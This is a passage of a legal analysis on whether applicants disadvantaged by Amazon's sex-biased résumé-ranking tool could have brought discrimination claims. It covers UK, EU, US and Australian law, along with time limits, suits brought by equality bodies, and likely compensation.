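Withdrawing the guidelines would help employers less than they might hope. The four-fifths rule is not in the statute, and courts could keep using significance tests without it. Employers would still face private lawsuits, but they would lose the official instructions for showing that a test is valid. They would probably have to rely on *Albemarle*, whose standard is no easier to meet.

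States can also act. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted in 2025 that the executive order might encourage state agencies to bring more disparate impact cases. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act separately bans practices with a disparate impact, and the June 2026 ruling let the California claims against Workday proceed. Even if federal courts adopted the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, California's courts could still read their own statute differently. But the US Constitution also binds the states, so laws like California's would be at risk too if the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids liability for disparities without likely intent.

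## Could anyone have sued Amazon?

A woman whom Amazon's recruiters passed over because of the tool may well have had a claim, at least if she wanted a job in Britain or the EU. But she could hardly have brought it in time, because the ordinary time limits in Britain and the United States had expired before Reuters revealed the tool in October 2018. Goodman wrote that week that lawsuits over a failure to hire are very rare, because someone who never got an interview can seldom identify the practice that led to her rejection.

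### The effect of "never used"

Amazon said that recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". If this meant that no recruiter ever acted on a ranking, it would defeat any claim, because discrimination law does not forbid building a biased model. If engineers scored old résumés to see how the software behaved, and no recruiter saw the results, the scores put nobody at a disadvantage.

But Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires. Section 39 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* prohibits discrimination "in the arrangements A makes for deciding to whom to offer employment", which covers more than evaluating candidates. Choosing whose résumé to open is an early part of deciding whom to hire. The section separately prohibits discrimination by not offering someone a job, so a woman who challenges the arrangements need not prove that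 she would have got the job.

Neither this section nor the EU directive sets a minimum amount of influence that a ranking must have. Partial reliance matters mainly because it shrinks the disadvantage. In the earlier example, a model recommended 46 of 800 men and four of 200 women. Suppose that recruiters contact 50 of these applicants, some from the model's list and the rest through searches that treat both sexes equally. On average, the results would be:

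| People contacted from the model's list | Men contacted | Women contacted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 43 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 10 | about 41 | about 9 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 1 |

Recruiters who "never relied solely" on the rankings could have produced any of the first three results. Even in the first, they might have carefully read every résumé on the list but none outside it.

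### People who never applied

Amazon's denial also refers to "candidates", which may not include people the software found on the web. Section 39 protects "a person" and does not mention an application, so it could cover a woman who never applied. An employer would answer that it fails to offer jobs to nearly everyone. That answer is good if the program never found her profile, but much weaker if the program scored her profile against men's for a particular job and left her off the list a recruiter read, because she then lost the same chance as a rejected applicant.

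EU law gives some support to a woman who never applied. In *NH v Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (2020), which concerned a lawyer who said on the radio that he would not hire gay people, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a restrictive reading of "conditions for access to employment". It cited its ruling in *Accept* (2013) that these conditions can include a recruitment policy that doesn't involve applications. *Accept* concerned a Romanian football club, and clubs scout players much as Amazon hoped to scout engineers. But both cases were about public statements, and after *Kratzer* an employer could object that a woman who was not looking for a job was not seeking employment.

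A woman who had not applied to Amazon would have more trouble suing in the United States, where the disparate impact provision of Title VII protects "employees or applicants for employment". In *Teamsters* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed people who had not applied to seek compensation if they could prove that an employer's discrimination had deterred them. Amazon's tool was secret, so it could not have deterred her from applying.

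### Edinburgh, Seattle and the place of the job

Amazon, a Seattle company, built the software in Edinburgh, but which country's law applied would usually depend more on where the job was. A woman who applied for a job in London could have relied on the Equality Act and, because the UK was then in the EU, on the EU court's rulings. For a job in Berlin, she would have relied on German law, which implements the same EU directive as the Equality Act.

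A woman who applied for a job in Seattle could have tried to argue that Amazon had made its "arrangements" in Edinburgh. Under the Act, tribunals decide how closely a claim must be connected with Britain, and hers would probably have been too remote. The applicant and the job were in America, and perhaps the recruiter was too, though nobody has reported where recruiters saw the rankings. She would have had to rely on Title VII. Title VII also protects American citizens who work abroad for American-controlled companies, so an American who applied in London might have had a claim in both countries.

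### Claims that came too late

Suppose a recruiter last looked at the rankings on 1 January 2017, about when Amazon disbanded the team. The ordinary limits would have expired as follows:

| Claim | Time limit | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, employment tribunal | 3 months | 31 March 2017 |
| United States, complaint to the EEOC in a state without its own enforcement agency | 180 days | 30 June 2017 |
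| United States, complaint to the EEOC in most states | 300 days | 28 October 2017 |

The British time limit has since doubled to six months, according to Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. But Seery (2026), a lawyer at the trade union law firm Thompsons, explains that the longer limit covers only acts on or after 1 October 2026.

Under section 123 of the *Equality Act 2010*, conduct that extends over a period counts as done at the end of it. A woman scored in 2015 might therefore have argued that the tool's use was one continuing practice, but even then the time limit for her claim would have expired by the end of March 2017. For a failure to act, time runs from the employer's decision not to act or, if there is no evidence of a decision, usually from the end of the period in which it might reasonably have acted. This rule is harder to use because it is unclear when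 Amazon should have contacted a woman who had never applied for a job there.

A tribunal can also allow any longer period it thinks "just and equitable", and some extensions have been very long. Mr Afolabi worked for a London council, which refused him an auditor's post in 1990. In 1999 he inspected his personnel file during another case and found evidence of race discrimination in that decision. According to the appeal tribunal's judgment, on the legal website BAILII, he had no earlier reason to look at the file and acted promptly after seeing it. The Court of Appeal upheld the extension, though the Law Gazette reports that his claim was almost nine years late.

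A woman who complained soon after the Reuters article would have been only about 18 months late, with as good a reason for the delay as Mr Afolabi had. However, he had found evidence about his own application, whereas the article contained nothing about hers. Amazon could also have said that it no longer had the scores. Tribunals may refuse extensions, and Moss (2021), in *The justice and equitability of time extensions*, notes that these decisions are hard to challenge. Anyone who first complained today would also have to explain the eight years since the article.

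In the United States, the time limit for bringing a claim generally starts to run when an applicant learns of her rejection, even if she doesn't yet suspect discrimination. *Zolotarev v. San Francisco* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court whose territory includes Seattle, concerned people who had sought permanent jobs with San Francisco's transport agency. The trial court had rejected two men's claims as too late because they had known, or should have known, for several years that they had not got the jobs. The case involved a different time limit from Title VII's, but *Pronechen v. Sec'y of U.S. Dep't of Homeland Sec* (2011) took the same approach.

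That ruling also describes an exception, equitable tolling, which extends the limit if a reasonable person would not have known in time that she might have a claim. Few people whom Amazon rejected in 2016 could have guessed that software had ranked them. A court might therefore have accepted a complaint filed soon after the article, though probably not one filed years later.

American claimants also benefit from *Lewis v. Chicago* (2010), in which the Supreme Court agreed with the US Department of Justice that an employer can violate Title VII each time it uses a discriminatory test's results to hire. A woman would not have had to complain when Amazon first adopted the tool, but the last period for filing a complaint would have started when Amazon last used it.

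### Suing without a victim

In some countries an organisation can sue even if no victim comes forward. The leading case is *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* (2008), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A director of Feryn, a Belgian company that installed doors, had said publicly that it could not employ "immigrants" as fitters because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. Belgium's equality body sued. The first court dismissed the case for lack of evidence that Feryn had turned down a particular person because of ethnic origin. The Court of Justice held that the statement was itself direct discrimination, since it was likely to discourage people from applying.

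In *NH*, the lawyer's firm was not recruiting and had no plans to, but an Italian court ordered him to pay €10,000 to a gay rights association. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that his remarks could fall within the law if their link to the firm's recruitment was not "hypothetical". It reasoned that the main selection in any recruitment process is between those who apply and those who don't.

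This reasoning doesn't fit a secret tool, because nobody was deterred from applying to Amazon by a ranking they had never heard of. The claimant would also have more to prove. Feryn's director had announced a discriminatory policy, and the company could defend itself by showing that it did not follow the policy in practice. Amazon publicly denied using its tool to evaluate candidates, so a claimant would have to show that it did.

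Still, *Feryn* confirms that discrimination can exist without an identified complainant and that countries may let equality bodies sue without one. The EU definition of indirect discrimination also covers a practice that "would put" women at a disadvantage. A body with such a right could have challenged the use of the rankings even if no rejected woman came forward. It would have needed evidence that recruiters consulted the rankings in its own country, and the Reuters article contained none.

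British law did not go this far. According to Northridge Law's *Legislation Update*, the *Equality Act 2010* required an identifiable victim until the government amended it to reflect *NH*. Since January 2024, section 60A has removed that requirement, but only for discriminatory statements directed to the public or a section of it, so it does not cover a score on a recruiter's screen. Only the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce the section.

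The Commission's general power to investigate was more promising. Section 123's time limit for tribunal claims did not apply to investigations, and the Reuters article gave the Commission reason to ask Amazon for its records. The Commission could have required changes but could not have awarded compensation, and investigating an abandoned tool may have seemed a poor use of its staff. A new team in Edinburgh was reportedly trying automated screening again, which was a better reason to investigate. There is no public sign that the Commission did so.

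### Who is responsible for a program's decision?

Responsibility is less certain in Australia than in the EU and the UK, because Australian law refers to direct discrimination by a "person". Sheard (2022) explains in *Employment Discrimination by Algorithm* that a company counts as a person but an algorithm does not. Employers can be liable for what their employees and agents do, but a program is neither. On a strict reading, nobody would be liable if software rejected applicants without human input.

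Sheard gets around this by treating the employer's decision to use a biased system as the discriminatory act. A claimant must then prove that the employer acted because of her sex, and Australia's highest court left two tests for this in *Purvis* (2003). Under the first, a court looks for the "true basis" of the decision, so an employer could answer that it used the software to save time. Under the second, the court asks why the claimant was treated as she was. The employer could then be liable even if it did not know about the bias, though Sheard admits that the reasoning is somewhat circular.

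A claim against Amazon would be easier in one respect, because recruiters looked at the rankings. The more a company insists that people made the decisions, the easier it is for a claimant to identify a "person" who treated her badly. But a recruiter who skipped her because she ranked 60th may not have known that her sex affected her rank. A claim of indirect discrimination avoids most of this difficulty, because an employer that requires applicants to reach a certain score has plainly imposed the requirement itself.

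The Australian Human Rights Commission proposed a presumption that organisations are legally liable for their automated decisions. Sheard prefers a rule written for discrimination law, modelled on a migration statute that treats a computer program's decisions as the minister's own. Employers would have a defence if they had taken reasonable precautions, such as an audit. Sheard's later paper, *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (2025), uses the phrase in its title to stress that the person using a system is responsible for it.

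### What could she recover?

Most applicants do not get the job, with or without a biased tool, so most successful claimants would recover little for lost earnings. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, a fair model would have recommended about ten women instead of four. Six of the 196 women it left out therefore lost a recommendation, but nobody can say which six. If one in five recommended people got a job, and the job was worth £40,000 more than the alternative, each woman's average loss would be:

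(6/196) × (1/5) × £40,000 ≈ £245

The loss to all 196 women is about £48,000. A tribunal would look at the individual claimant, so a strong engineer would get more and a weak one perhaps nothing.

A British tribunal can also compensate her for injury to feelings. For claims brought in October 2018, official guidance suggested £900 to £8,600 in less serious cases.

EU law requires penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but countries may cap compensation for applicants who would not have got the job anyway. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a cap of three months' salary for these applicants, provided that the employer proves they would not have been hired. In *Feryn*, it suggested that when an equality body sues without an identifiable victim, a national court might publicise its finding at the employer's expense, order the employer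 to stop the practice, impose a fine or award damages to the equality body. Amazon had already abandoned its tool, so an order to stop using it would have had no effect.

An American claimant would get no back pay if Amazon would have rejected her anyway. Even if she proved intentional discrimination, she would get no damages if Amazon showed that it would have rejected her regardless of her sex. The court could still declare that Amazon had broken the law and order it to pay her lawyers' fees.
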